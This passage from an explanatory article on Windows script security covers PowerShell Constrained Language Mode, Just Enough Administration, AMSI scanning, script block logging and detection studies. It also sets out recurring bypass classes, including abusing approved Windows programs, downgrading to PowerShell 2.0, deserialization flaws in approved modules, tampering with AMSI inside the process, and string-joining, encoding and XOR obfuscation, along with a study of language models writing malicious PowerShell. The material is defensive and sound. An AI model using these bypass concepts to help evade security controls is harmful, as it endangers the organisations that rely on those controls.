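**Function exports** raise the same problem for modules. A module's private helper functions may be powerful because their author expected only the module to call them, so authors have to list the module's public commands by name. A wildcard could export the helpers. It could also export functions from a script that an attacker had placed where an approved module would dot-source it, and the planted script could then reach the module's private functions. In Constrained Language Mode, PowerShell also prevents users from loading an ordinary script file as a module, which would make all its functions public, and from using the operator that runs a command inside a module's private scope.

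**Command discovery** is how PowerShell finds the code for a command name. An attacker could define a function with the same name as a command that an approved script uses and wait for the script to call it. PowerShell prevents this by hiding functions defined in unapproved code when an approved function looks for a command.

Type conversion between a constrained prompt and an approved module mostly causes trouble for legitimate users. Microsoft gives the example of an approved module whose command, Create-ConnectionOnPort, expects a ConnectionPort object. When a user passes the number 22, PowerShell would normally convert it by running the ConnectionPort constructor. It blocks the conversion here because the request comes from a constrained prompt, so the command fails before its own code starts. Module authors can avoid this by accepting plain numbers and text as parameters.

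If an approved script uses New-Module to build a module from a block of code, PowerShell runs that block in Constrained Language Mode in case it came from somewhere else. On a machine with a policy, PowerShell also constrains anything typed into its debugger and disables Enter-PSHostProcess, a command that attaches to another PowerShell session on the same computer. Without these measures, a user could pause an approved script and type commands with its privileges.

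Some of these rules apply even to approved scripts, so Full Language Mode is slightly more restricted under a policy than on a machine without one. Microsoft has also had to add restrictions over time, as with ScheduledJob, because a mistake in any feature that passes code or data between the modes can let unapproved code escape Constrained Language Mode.

### One script, before and after approval

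This script reports how much space is left on a computer's main disk, rounded to one decimal place:

```powershell
$disk = Get-CimInstance Win32_LogicalDisk -Filter "DeviceID='C:'"
$free = $disk.FreeSpace / 1GB
$free = [System.Math]::Round($free, 1)
"Free space on C: $free GB"
```

The example laptop's policy doesn't cover the script, so PowerShell runs it in Constrained Language Mode. The first line uses a command from a Windows module to get information about the disk, and it works. The second line reads a property and does a division, which the mode also permits.

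The third line fails because it calls a method of System.Math, the .NET type for mathematical functions, and that type is not on the list. PowerShell displays the error "Method invocation is supported only on core types in this language mode". Rounding a number is harmless, but PowerShell checks only the type, not whether a particular call is dangerous.

By default, PowerShell continues after an error of this kind. The variable still holds the old value, so the fourth line prints something like "Free space on C: 118.372158050537 GB". This output is only untidy, but in a longer script a failed line can leave wrong data for every line after it. Administrators should therefore check for errors, not just that the script reached its end. Under an audit-mode policy, PowerShell 7.4 records what Constrained Language Mode would have restricted and lets the script continue, which can help administrators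 find problems before enforcement begins.

To approve the script, the administrator signs it with the organisation's code-signing certificate, which adds a signature block to the end of the file, and adds a signer rule to the policy. For example, Microsoft's sample signer rule for Defender for Endpoint scripts contains a value that identifies the certificate authority and the name of the publisher to whom the authority issued the certificate. The rule therefore approves the Defender team's scripts but not those of other publishers with certificates from the same authority.

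When the user runs the file again, Windows matches the signature to the rule, PowerShell runs the same code in Full Language Mode, and the last line prints "Free space on C: 118.4 GB". If the user then types the third line at the prompt, it fails with the same error, because the approval applies only to the file. If the user edits the file, the signature no longer matches and the script is unapproved again.

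The administrator could also have done without approval. The mode permits conversion to whole numbers, so she could have replaced the third line with `$free = [int]$free` and accepted "118 GB" as the output.

#### Scripts in several files

Approving scripts is harder when one script loads another. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) describes a main script that dot-sources a helper file. A function in the helper calls a .NET method. If neither file is approved, both run in Constrained Language Mode. The main script can load the helper, but the function fails when it calls the method.

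An administrator might sign only the helper, because the error occurred there. The main script then can't load it, since the two files run in different modes. Everything works only after she signs both. Microsoft advises keeping all parts of a script in the same mode, which means checking that every part is safe to run with the full language.

A user's PowerShell profile, a script that runs each time PowerShell starts, can't use the full language under an application control policy, even if it is signed. PowerShell dot-sources the profile into the interactive session, which the policy always constrains. An unsigned profile therefore runs in Constrained Language Mode, and a signed one fails to load because its language mode differs from the session's. Microsoft recommends keeping profiles simple and leaving them unapproved.

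### Why setting the mode by hand protects nothing

Anyone can put a PowerShell session into Constrained Language Mode by setting the LanguageMode property, which is useful for testing whether a script will work under a policy. As the PowerShell team points out in its 2017 post, this provides no protection, because the user can start another PowerShell session with the full language.

Soon after Constrained Language Mode appeared, MattG was studying PowerShell on a Surface tablet and found an environment variable, a named setting that programs read when they start, that made new sessions begin in the mode. He suggested it as a very simple way for administrators to secure PowerShell on their computers. The PowerShell team later called it unwise to rely on the variable for enforcement. The team had built it for debugging and testing and had never documented it, and an attacker can easily change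 its value. The team had also left in a testing feature that does the opposite, giving certain scripts the full language based on their file names. Neither feature can override an App Control policy that covers ordinary programs.

Under an application control policy, PowerShell takes its language mode from Windows, so starting another session doesn't remove the restrictions. The policy also controls native programs, which a constrained session can still start. Without a policy, these include any program the user has just downloaded, and a user who can run his own .exe file doesn't need PowerShell's access to .NET.

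Microsoft adds that such policies matter on valuable systems because they also restrict administrators, including malicious ones and attackers with a stolen administrator password. AppLocker's default script rules, by contrast, exempt local administrators.

The mode's dependence on a policy also makes it less useful outside Windows. PowerShell runs on Linux and macOS, but the 2017 post describes detecting a system-wide policy as a Windows-only feature. A constrained session on Linux would rely only on a setting that the user can change.

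### Every approved module needs review

After turning on a policy, an organisation will usually find that many of its advanced management scripts no longer work. Adding the scripts' signer to the policy fixes this quickly, but it also lets all that code run in Full Language mode, in a session where an unapproved user can call its public functions with any input.

Suppose a company approves a reporting module with a function that reads a template and compiles any C# code inside it, so that colleagues can produce elaborate charts. A user at a constrained prompt can't compile C# himself, but he can write a template and pass it to the function. The function runs in Full Language Mode, so his code runs too. He has bypassed the policy even though it is correct, PowerShell enforced it, and the function worked as its author intended.

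The PowerShell team advises checking any module that the policy trusts, including modules written without attackers in mind, for two kinds of flaw. A function may let a caller inject code, or the module may expose private functions. Before application control, such functions posed little danger, because a user who could run PowerShell could already compile C#.

PSScriptAnalyzer, Microsoft's tool for checking PowerShell code, can automate some of the review. It warns about Invoke-Expression by default. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer Rules* also lists a rule called UseConstrainedLanguageMode, which is off by default. Judging by its name, this rule should help authors find code that Constrained Language Mode would reject. Such a tool can pick out suspicious commands, but somebody still has to read the module to work out what a hostile caller could do with it.

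An organisation can also approve less code by leaving scripts unapproved if they work in the constrained mode, or would with a small change like the one to the disk script. For scripts that need approval, Microsoft advises writing a narrow rule based on the publisher and recording who asked for it, why, and when it expires or comes up for review. Ansible's *Windows App Control*, guidance for a tool that manages many computers at once, recommends trusting Ansible's certificate in a supplemental policy, which administrators can apply only to the machines where they use Ansible.

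### Just Enough Administration

Constrained Language Mode still lets users run nearly all of PowerShell's commands, which is too much access for someone who needs to do one job on an important server. Microsoft has a separate feature for that case, Just Enough Administration (JEA), which limits a remote PowerShell session to the commands an administrator has chosen for the user's role.

In Microsoft's example, a company runs its DNS server, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, on the same machine as its domain controller, which manages the whole organisation's accounts. Staff need administrator rights on that machine to repair the DNS service, and those rights also give them control over every account. With JEA, the company can instead give the DNS staff a session containing only the commands for jobs such as restarting the service. The staff connect with ordinary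 accounts, and JEA runs the commands under a temporary privileged account. JEA can also keep a transcript of everything they do.

JEA sessions use NoLanguage mode, so users can't store a result in a variable or inspect its properties. Microsoft's *Using JEA* gives the example of starting a virtual machine. Saving the machine in a variable and then starting it causes an error, but passing the output of one command directly to the next works. For longer tasks, users can import the remote commands into a session on their own computer and write scripts around them there. The commands still run on the server, within the limits of the user's role.

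Unlike Constrained Language Mode, JEA does not need an application control policy, but it restricts users only within the remote session. By default, even an unprivileged user can sign in to a Windows machine directly and open unconstrained PowerShell, so Microsoft advises administrators to deny local logon to accounts that should reach a machine only through JEA. A reporting function that compiles its caller's code would be as dangerous in a JEA session as in an approved module, so the commands offered to each role need the same review as approved modules.

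## Scanning and recording script code with AMSI and PowerShell logging

Script rules and Constrained Language Mode don't check what a script is meant to do. An approved script can still do damage if an attacker has stolen the key that signed it, and an unapproved one can do damage with ordinary commands, as the script that copied the spreadsheet did. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets the installed antivirus product read code before it runs, and PowerShell's script block logging records the code for later review.

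### Why antivirus products need the script host's help

Antivirus products catch much known malware with signatures, which are patterns that match a particular harmful program. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* shows how malware authors escape them, starting from a PowerShell script that prints a one-line taunt. A signature that searches for that line catches the script easily, so the author begins to disguise it:

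1. **Joined strings.** The author splits the line into pieces, and the script joins them and passes the result to Invoke-Expression to run as code. Antivirus products respond by working out what the joined text would be. This is fragile, because a language offers many ways to write and combine strings.
2. **Encoding.** The author writes the line in Base64, a standard way of representing any data as plain characters. Most antivirus products can decode it.
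3. **Simple encryption.** The script scrambles the line with an XOR operation, which combines each character with a key, and unscrambles it while running. Antivirus products generally don't follow the script that far, so vendors write signatures for the scrambling method. According to Microsoft, signatures of this sort make up the vast majority of those for script malware.

The last response fails when the disguise is so simple that a signature for it would flag too many harmless scripts. Microsoft's example is a short script that downloads a web page and runs part of its contents. The harmful code also goes straight from the network into memory, so the antivirus product has no file to scan.

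However elaborate the disguise, the script has to remove it before the code can run, because PowerShell can't execute scrambled text. AMSI puts the scan at that point. This harmless script uses the joining trick:

```powershell
$text = "Write-Output 'Meeting " + "at noon'"
Invoke-Expression $text
```

PowerShell submits code for scanning twice here. It first sends the two lines as written, in which the phrase "Meeting at noon" does not appear unbroken. Invoke-Expression then receives the joined text, which PowerShell treats as new code and submits as `Write-Output 'Meeting at noon'`. A signature for the phrase would match only the second submission. Microsoft demonstrated the same effect with an XOR-scrambled test sample typed at the prompt, with no file involved. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus product included with Windows, detected it with its ordinary signature for the sample.

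### One scan from start to finish

PowerShell requests the scan just before it compiles the code, as *Hijacking .NET to Defend PowerShell* (2017) describes. The steps below follow *Better know a data source*, Astle and Graeber's guide for security analysts.

1. PowerShell loads amsi.dll, the AMSI library, into its own process and calls a function named AmsiInitialize.
2. It opens a session. Requests in one session belong together, so the antivirus product can consider several fragments of a program at once, when each might look innocent alone.
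3. It passes the code to AmsiScanBuffer or AmsiScanString, along with its own name and version. If the code came from a file, it also supplies the file's path.
4. The library hands the code to a provider, a DLL that the antivirus vendor has listed in the Windows registry. Defender's provider is called MpOav.dll.
5. The provider examines the code and returns a number.
6. PowerShell runs the code or refuses to, depending on the number.

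The provider also runs inside the PowerShell process. Microsoft's *Developer audience, and sample code* makes this a requirement for vendors.

The number has four possible meanings:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider knows the code to be good |
| 1 | The provider did not detect anything |
| 16384 to 20479 | An administrator's policy blocks the code |
| 32768 | The provider considers the code malicious |

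A result of 1 means only that the provider recognised nothing. In one test, Astle and Graeber used Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), the Windows service for querying and managing a computer, to run a small script whenever somebody started Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Attackers use WMI in this way to stay on a machine. The result was 1, perhaps because the script only wrote the date to a file. The AMSI event still contained the script's full text, so an analyst could read it and ask who had put it there.

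If the provider reports malicious code, the antivirus product may respond itself, for example by quarantining a file. Otherwise, the calling program determines whether the code runs. Kaspersky's *AMSI Protection* explains that the company's component can only detect a threat and notify the calling program, which must then stop the action. Script rules also depend on the script host to enforce them.

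### How Office scans macros

Microsoft Office lets macros written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) start without first submitting their text for scanning. As a macro runs, Office keeps a rolling record of its calls to Windows interfaces, COM objects and VBA functions, including the values it passes to them. When the macro attempts a call that Microsoft has marked as high risk, Office halts it and sends the record to the antivirus provider. If the provider finds the behaviour harmless, the macro continues. If not, Office closes the session, and the antivirus product can quarantine the document.

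Obfuscating the macro hardly matters with this design, because the record contains the actual calls and values. However, the macro runs until its first high-risk call before a scan happens, and a macro that never makes such a call never triggers a scan. The record also has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest entries, so a macro that makes many calls could erase early evidence.

Windows Script Host may also wait for a trigger, such as a script creating a potentially dangerous object, according to *Defensive Technology*, a post on text/plain, the personal blog of a Microsoft employee who works on Defender. The host's programmers choose the triggers and have to balance security against speed.

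### What PowerShell 7.3 added

Scanning each block of code before it runs misses values that the script calculates later. For example, a script might join several fragments into a web address and pass it to a .NET method that downloads a file. The address isn't code, so PowerShell doesn't submit it as a new block, and the scanner receives only the fragments and the instructions for joining them. *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings* (Hendler, Kels and Rubin, 2019) describes this exception to the general rule that AMSI delivers plain code.

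A small experiment in *PowerPeeler* (2024), a paper on a tool for deobfuscating PowerShell scripts, suggests that the exception matters. The researchers took a well-known malicious sample that Defender recognised and obfuscated it in ten ways. All ten versions ran to the end in ordinary PowerShell, and Defender judged them harmless. Defender blocked all ten when they ran in the researchers' modified PowerShell, which sent AMSI a fuller record of what each script did as it ran. The experiment used only one sample and one antivirus product, so it supports sending more detail but can't show how much more malware Defender would catch in general.

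Since version 7.3, PowerShell has submitted every .NET method call to AMSI, as well as every block of code. Just before each call, it sends the method's name and arguments, so in the download example the scanner receives the complete address. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, does not submit method calls.

The extra scanning slows some scripts down. According to *Mitigating the Impact of PSAMSIMethodInvocationLogging on PowerShell Performance*, a developer's note on the change, Microsoft has partly solved the problem, but loops that call methods many times with long strings are still extremely slow when Defender's real-time protection is on. Some PowerShell users also objected that the scanned values may include passwords or database contents. Others replied that antivirus software can usually read a program's memory anyway, so anyone who doesn't trust it with this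 data shouldn't have it installed.

### Which programs call AMSI

Any program can call AMSI. This table combines the list in Astle and Graeber's guide with Microsoft's documentation and later additions that text/plain describes.

| Caller | What it submits |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | Each block of code and, since 7.3, each .NET method call |
| VBScript and JScript | Sequences of operations that the script performs |
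| Office VBA macros and Excel 4.0 macros | Records of operations |
| WMI | Sequences of WMI operations |
| .NET Framework 4.8 and later | Whole compiled libraries that a program loads from memory |
| Volume Shadow Copy Service, which makes backup snapshots | Requests to delete or resize snapshots |
| User Account Control, the prompt for administrator rights | Programs and installers that request those rights |
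| Exchange Server | Message headers, after an attempt to remove personal information |
| SharePoint, as an option | Headers and bodies of incoming web requests |
| The Run dialog, in test versions of Windows in June 2026 | Text that the user pasted from the internet |

The Run dialog is on the list because of ClickFix attacks, in which a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into Windows and run it. The victim enters the command as text, so it may reach an interpreter without any file existing.

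Web browsers do not submit the JavaScript on web pages, because they already confine it and scanning would slow every page for little benefit.

Microsoft states that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl, though Python has its own events that a program could use for a similar check. On the example laptop, PowerShell would submit the unapproved script to the antivirus product for scanning, but the Python interpreter would run the Python version without submitting it.

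### Script block logging

Script block logging makes PowerShell record the content of every script block it processes in the Windows event log as event 4104, according to Microsoft. A script block is a unit of PowerShell code, from one typed command to a whole script. The record includes code that a script builds in memory, so the two-line example above would leave both the joining instructions and the finished command in the log. TechTarget's *Set up PowerShell script block logging for added security* notes that an investigator can then compare the disguised code with what it became.

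Logging helps when the scan fails, although it doesn't block code itself. Suppose an attacker runs a new tool on Monday that no antivirus product recognises. AMSI returns "not detected" and the tool runs. On Thursday the vendor publishes a signature, which protects the machine from then on but can't undo what the tool did on Monday. If the organisation kept its logs, an investigator can search Monday's events for the same code, find every machine where it ran, and read what it did there.

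The log also helps when App Control records a misleading "blocked" event for an unapproved script that PowerShell ran in Constrained Language Mode. The script block event contains the script's commands, so the investigator could see that one of them copied a spreadsheet.

Administrators turn logging on through Group Policy, the Windows system for applying settings to many computers, or in the registry. The setting affects new PowerShell sessions. Several details can leave gaps:

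- **Two versions, two logs.** Windows PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7 have separate settings and write to separate logs, though both use event 4104. TrustedSec, a security company, warns that an analyst who searches only one log will lose track of an attacker who switches between versions.
- **Updates.** After updating PowerShell 7, an administrator has to run a supplied script that registers the new version's event provider with Windows.
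- **Secrets.** Scripts often contain passwords, and the log copies them. Microsoft recommends Protected Event Logging, which encrypts the content of the events, for any use beyond diagnostics.
- **Tampering.** An attacker with administrator rights can turn logging off. Elastic's *PowerShell Script Block Logging Disabled* is a detection rule that looks for this change in the registry every five minutes.

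Windows can forward events to a central server, which puts a copy out of the attacker's reach, but the volume can be large. Hendler and colleagues counted 373.6 million AMSI scan events in one week at one large antivirus company. Script block events are different, but a company of that size should expect to store many of them.

### How well detection works

Several years ago, Hendler and colleagues compared AMSI data with command-line logs from the same week. Command-line logging is an older method that records how each PowerShell process was started. AMSI produced more than twice as many events, because one command can lead to several pieces of code. It also captured far more of each program. More than 8% of the AMSI events contained at least 16,000 characters of code, against fewer than 0.0008% of the command-line events. A command line that starts a script file contains only the file's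 name, while AMSI receives the file's contents.

Hendler and colleagues then trained machine-learning models to recognise malicious PowerShell in the AMSI data. They collected malicious code by running known malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The harmless code came from the company's machines that had shown no sign of infection in the previous 30 days. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 116,976 pieces of code, of which 5,383 were malicious. They trained the models on code from May to July 2018 and tested them on 10,136 pieces from August to October.

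The best model detected 89.4% of the malicious code while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the harmless code. In the test set, it caught about 1,190 malicious pieces, missed about 140 and raised at most eight or nine false alarms. Two simpler methods, which counted short sequences of characters or words, caught 64% to 67% under the same limit on false alarms.

The researchers set such a low limit on false alarms because there were so many events. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of 373.6 million events, it would raise nearly 374,000 false alarms a week. Many events are copies of the same code, so analysts could group them, but even a small fraction of those alarms would overwhelm a security team. On a common measure of accuracy across all possible limits, every model in the study scored above 0.987 out of 1, including the simple ones that missed a third of the malware.

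Newer code was harder to recognise. The best model caught 92.9% of malicious code from the period it was trained on. Before that training, it had learned how PowerShell's words relate to one another from a large collection of ordinary, unlabelled scripts. A version without this pretraining caught 92.8% of malicious code from the training period but 77.5% of newer malicious code. Similar pretraining let another model in the study treat a command and its abbreviation as equivalent, even though the abbreviation had appeared only in harmless training code.

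These results may be too high because the researchers left out code that appeared in both malicious and harmless settings, which a real detector can't skip. They may also be too low because the researchers removed repeated code, and a real detector would get repeats of known malware right. From April 2019 the company used the best model on its customers' AMSI events. Over three months the model processed more than 3 billion events, and on average more than 80% of its alerts were correct. That figure does not measure how much malware it missed. The model ran in the cloud on events that customers' computers had reported, so it raised alerts for people to follow up and did not decide in real time whether code could run.

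Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models*, trained models to find scripts that secretly use a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. They combined 500 such scripts with an existing collection of 1,770 malicious and 4,819 harmless ones. Their best model found 96.6% of the malicious scripts, and 96.1% of the scripts it flagged were malicious. They worked with script files, not with code captured by AMSI or logging, and gave no false-positive rate. If the test data contained equal numbers of malicious and harmless scripts, as the paper implies, the false-positive rate would be about 4%, about forty times the limit in the 2018 tests. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. For example, one table lists 870 harmless and 300 malicious scripts in a validation set of 800.

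Another 2026 paper, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, shows how false alarms lead maintainers to revise rules already in use. One public rule from late 2021 looked for PowerShell started by certain Windows services, a sign that an attacker may be controlling the machine remotely. Its maintainers later excluded a common software distribution tool that kept triggering it, and by early 2026 they had also excluded some ordinary scheduled tasks and service activity. The rule needed these changes even though it uses records of which program started which and never reads a script's code. Neither paper measures detection on AMSI data, and the 2018 figures are still the most direct evidence of both kinds of error together.

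### What AMSI cannot do

Like other antivirus scanning, AMSI allows code by default, so new malware can run before it is recognized. Code that is harmful only because of who runs it can also run. For example, the script that copied the spreadsheet uses the same command as many legitimate backup scripts, so a scanner that blocked the command would block those scripts too.

Malicious code may also become harder to recognise as attackers use AI to write it. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato et al., 2026) reports on training small, openly available language models to write malicious PowerShell from descriptions of real malware. The generated scripts often differed considerably in text from the originals, but caused much the same malicious events when run in Windows, with a median overlap of 84.5%. The study did not measure whether antivirus products caught the scripts, but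 signatures that match text would clearly become less effective if attackers could easily produce differently worded versions. Records of behaviour, like Office's record of macro calls, should be affected less.

Of the 830 real scripts that Pianese and colleagues first collected, however, a detection tool flagged only 25% as disguised, even though one suspicious line was enough to flag a script. The collection included published attack tools as well as malware from real incidents, so the proportion in actual attacks may differ.

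AMSI's other main weakness is that its library and the vendor's provider both run inside the process of the script host that requests the scan. Code that already controls part of that process may be able to interfere with the scan, and such tampering is a recurring way to bypass AMSI. According to text/plain, most of these techniques require the attacker to have partly compromised the computer already, while AMSI is largely meant to prevent the initial compromise.

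#### Criticism from inside Microsoft

The same Microsoft employee went further in text/plain's *Participatory Extensible Security* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He likes that a program such as Word can ask for a scan at the best moment, after it has decrypted a document and before a macro does anything powerful, without knowing which antivirus product is installed. But he objects to how Microsoft built this, in the style of the company's interfaces from the late 1990s.

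Loading the provider into the calling program saves time because Windows doesn't have to start another process or copy data to it. But a fault in the provider crashes the program. Users usually get no helpful message, and may see several unrelated programs crash without learning that the cause is the same. A slow provider is just as hard to identify, since most programs don't show that a scan is in progress. Windows also allows several providers at once, and their delays can add up.

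Windows lets protected processes load only DLLs with particular signatures, which Microsoft says other vendors cannot get for their AMSI providers. A protected process therefore skips these providers, and Windows writes errors to the event log, which Microsoft advises filtering out. User Account Control avoids the conflict by running providers in a separate protected process, but only members of Microsoft's partner programme for antivirus vendors can take part.

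AMSI's generality also has both advantages and drawbacks. The scan function takes a block of data, its length and a name, with little information about what the data is. When SharePoint began submitting web requests, existing antivirus products could scan them without changes, but some products might never have handled such data. A provider that misinterprets its input could flag harmless material, slow down or crash. A provider that looks for compiled malware will find nothing useful in a pasted command, even when it works properly.

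The post proposes measuring how much each provider slows programs down and showing users the results. It also calls for an interface that supplies more context, accepts more kinds of scan result and keeps the vendor's code out of the calling program. It expresses hope that Microsoft will eventually move AMSI's functions into the Windows Endpoint Security Platform, which the company is building for security products. Moving the provider out of the process would prevent its faults from crashing PowerShell, but PowerShell would still have to submit the code and enforce the result.

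## The recurring kinds of bypass and which of them Microsoft fixes

Each control described so far relies on an assumption about the programs or people on a machine. Script rules, for example, assume that an approved script host will enforce the decision it gets from Windows. Most bypasses work because one of these assumptions is false, and the same few assumptions have failed repeatedly. Microsoft offers some remedy for most of these failures, but it commits to fixing only some of them as security flaws.

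### Approved programs that can run other code

Many programs that come with Windows can do much more than the job an administrator approves them for. Developers need tools that compile source code, and administrators need tools that run scripts or start other programs. An attacker who already has some access to the machine can use these tools to run code that the policy would otherwise block.

The starting policies make bypasses more likely, according to *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, a post by a security vendor also called App Control. They trust every program that comes with Windows, and some organisations also trust everything Microsoft has signed. Hundreds of programs qualify, and an attacker needs only one that can run other code.

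Microsoft's main remedy is a list of recommended block rules, which it maintains with the help of outside researchers. The rules cover legitimate programs that attackers could use to get around a policy. Once administrators add the rules to a base policy, Windows blocks these programs even if a broader rule allows them.

Microsoft's recommended block list had 22 entries in the copy that harlan4096 posted on a security forum, in *Microsoft recommended block rules*, at about the time of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert, *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019). By May 2022 it had 41, including all 22 of the earlier entries, according to the copy in Born City's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), a post on a German technology blog.

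Seven of the 19 additions came from products the list already covered. Three were libraries from MSBuild, Microsoft's tool for building software, and four were parts of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Blocking each product's main program was presumably not enough, because its other files offered similar abilities. The additions also included both Windows Script Host programs, even though that host checks script files against the policy.

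The list has grown again since 2022. *Signed, Trusted, Abused* mentions an entry that the 2022 copy lacks, for IntuneWindowsAgent.exe, which is part of Microsoft's service for managing company devices. Older versions of that program had a flaw that mattered when a policy trusted it to install other software. The list's growth depends on how many researchers look for such programs and report them, so it is not evidence that Windows is becoming less secure.

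#### What the block list costs

Blocking a legitimate program causes trouble for the people who use it. Microsoft advises blocking each program on the list unless the business absolutely needs it. It recommends allowing MSBuild on machines where developers build software and blocking it on other users' devices. Developers' computers, which often hold valuable source code, therefore keep a tool that can compile and run new code. The Canadian agency advised administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs that nobody was using.

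Each policy change slows .NET programs until .NET has rebuilt their native files, so Microsoft advises against updating policies often. An organisation that follows this advice will be late in blocking newly listed programs. It can instead update promptly and make .NET rebuild the files immediately, which Microsoft also suggests.

Mistakes in Microsoft's published rules spread to everyone who copies them. The security company Varonis reported in *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) that a mistyped version limit could have let some altered programs avoid being blocked. Microsoft corrected its page, but organisations that had already copied the error had to correct their own policies. Varonis did not consider the error critical, because a policy that allows only signed programs would still have stopped the altered copies.

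The block list is also limited, like antivirus software, to programs that somebody has reported, and a policy that trusts everything from Microsoft will still run the rest. *Signed, Trusted, Abused* recommends treating the list as a supplement to narrow allow rules. Narrow rules take more work, because the administrator has to find out which Windows programs people need. According to Microsoft's guidance, Australia requires the block list in any case for the upper two maturity levels of its Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures.

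Microsoft also warns that an application approved in AppLocker can contain instructions that make AppLocker skip its rules for programs or libraries that the application loads. This is one reason it advises examining each application before approving it.

### Older engines without the controls

A rule for PowerShell works as intended only if every copy of PowerShell enforces the same restrictions. PowerShell 2.0, which came with Windows 7, doesn't, because it predates Constrained Language Mode, App Control support, AMSI scanning and script block logging. If the policy allowed that engine, a script run in it could therefore escape the language restrictions, the antivirus scan and the log.

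Microsoft deprecated PowerShell 2.0 in 2017, which meant that it advised people to stop using it, but kept it in Windows as an optional feature for old software. Microsoft's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025) and a copy of another Microsoft notice on the website of the IT company itelio give the dates on which it finally went:

- **July 2025:** Microsoft removed it from the test versions of Windows that it calls Insider builds.
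- **August 2025:** the monthly non-security update removed it from Windows 11, version 24H2.
- **September 2025:** the monthly security update removed it from Windows Server 2025.

Later releases of both systems don't include it either. The removal does not cover older versions of Windows, so administrators have to check those machines for the optional feature and turn it off.

Microsoft removed PowerShell 2.0 eight years after deprecating it, which shows how much compatibility can delay a security fix. When a script or scheduled task now specifies version 2.0, Windows starts version 5.1, which enforces the newer controls. Most scripts still work, though a few may depend on quirks of the old engine. Some old installers fail because they try to turn on a feature that no longer exists. Microsoft advises upgrading such software, including old versions of its own Exchange, SharePoint and SQL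 Server products.

As a last resort, Microsoft also provides a package that restores PowerShell 2.0, and an administrator has to install it. An organisation that wants to keep the old engine out still needs a policy that blocks it. The block list includes System.Management.Automation.dll, the library that contains the PowerShell engine. But an organisation that uses PowerShell can't block every version of that library, so its rules have to distinguish old versions from new ones.

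Updating a program doesn't solve this problem by itself, because older copies keep their valid signatures. BGInfo, a Microsoft tool that displays information about a computer on its desktop, had a vulnerability that Microsoft fixed in version 4.22. Earlier copies still have the flaw and Microsoft's signature, so a publisher rule without a minimum version would approve them. Microsoft therefore recommends installing the latest version and blocking versions before 4.22.

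### Flaws in approved code and between language modes

Approved PowerShell code often runs in the same session as unapproved code, so Constrained Language Mode depends on approved code safely handling anything that unapproved code gives it. The company whose reporting module compiled its users' C# templates wrongly assumed that the module could do this, and Microsoft made the same mistake with one of its own modules.

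Microsoft disclosed that flaw in May 2018 as CVE-2018-0958, its identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the copy of Microsoft's advisory in STAR Labs' *CVE-2018-0958* (2018), an attacker with ordinary access to a machine could use the flaw to bypass a policy that covered user-mode code. Microsoft credited Lee Christensen with finding it. The company rated the flaw "Important", knew of no attacks that used it and thought them unlikely. It released updates for 14 products, all versions of Windows 10 or Windows Server.

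The advisory attributes the flaw only to the way Windows validated policies. On 17 May, the PowerShell team updated its 2017 post about Constrained Language Mode and traced the problem to deserialization, the rebuilding of .NET objects from stored data, in ScheduledJob, a module for running PowerShell jobs at set times. Deserialization is generally dangerous when the stored data determines which types of object the program creates. A user at a constrained prompt can't create most .NET objects, but an approved module runs in Full Language Mode and could create them while reading data the user has altered.

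PowerShell now disables the whole ScheduledJob module under a policy, which is safer than searching for each dangerous type because any type missed in the search would leave the flaw open. Administrators who used the module had to move their jobs to the Windows Task Scheduler, and anyone who read only the advisory would not have known why the jobs had stopped. The change also disabled the module for AppLocker users, who received the same protection.

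Other flaws followed the same pattern. According to FortiGuard Labs' *Microsoft Device Guard Code Integrity Policy CVE-2018-8201 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, an attacker could bypass the code integrity policy by injecting code into a trusted PowerShell process. FortiGuard Labs describes CVE-2018-8221 in the same words. In April 2026 Microsoft fixed another PowerShell flaw, CVE-2026-26143, caused by improper input validation, according to stack.watch's *Microsoft PowerShell Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). The record does not identify which security feature attackers could bypass, so it is unclear whether it was Constrained Language Mode.

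Microsoft can repair its own modules this way, but each organisation has to find the flaws in the modules it writes and approves. People who tried to restrict Python from inside the interpreter ran into the same problem.

### Interference with AMSI inside the process

AMSI depends on the program that requests a scan working as intended. Code that gains enough control over the script host's process can interfere with the scan request or its result, and the scanner has no independent way to detect this.

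Windows protects processes from each other, but it generally doesn't protect one part of a process from the rest. Interference with AMSI usually comes after the first compromise, so it matters most to an organisation that relies on AMSI to catch everything an intruder runs afterwards.

Constrained Language Mode stops unapproved PowerShell code from calling the Windows interfaces that a program would normally use to alter its own memory, so App Control makes tampering with AMSI much harder than it would be without a policy. Antivirus products can also treat the attempt itself as malicious, and script block logging may record the code used. Both help only if the product or an analyst recognises the attempt, and neither guarantees that the next scan is reliable.

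The text/plain post proposed moving the vendor's provider out of the process. This would be a more thorough remedy, but it would slow scans and require vendors to change their products. Hostile code in the script host could still stop the host from requesting a scan.

### Administrators who switch the controls off

Administrators can change security settings, remove software and uninstall updates because their job requires it. Application control therefore limits an attacker only while the attacker lacks administrator rights, or while something outside the machine prevents administrators from changing the policy.

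A signed App Control policy sets that outside limit, provided the organisation keeps the signing key away from the machines and people the policy restricts. The organisation must also sign every change, so correcting a policy that blocks something essential takes longer. AppLocker sets no such limit on local administrators.

An Australian government control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-0846*, makes a similar exception. It forbids users to disable, bypass or escape application control. It exempts local administrators and "break glass" accounts, which organisations keep for emergencies. The exemption lets somebody repair a machine that a bad policy has disabled, but it also covers an attacker who steals one of these accounts.

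### Microsoft's servicing criteria

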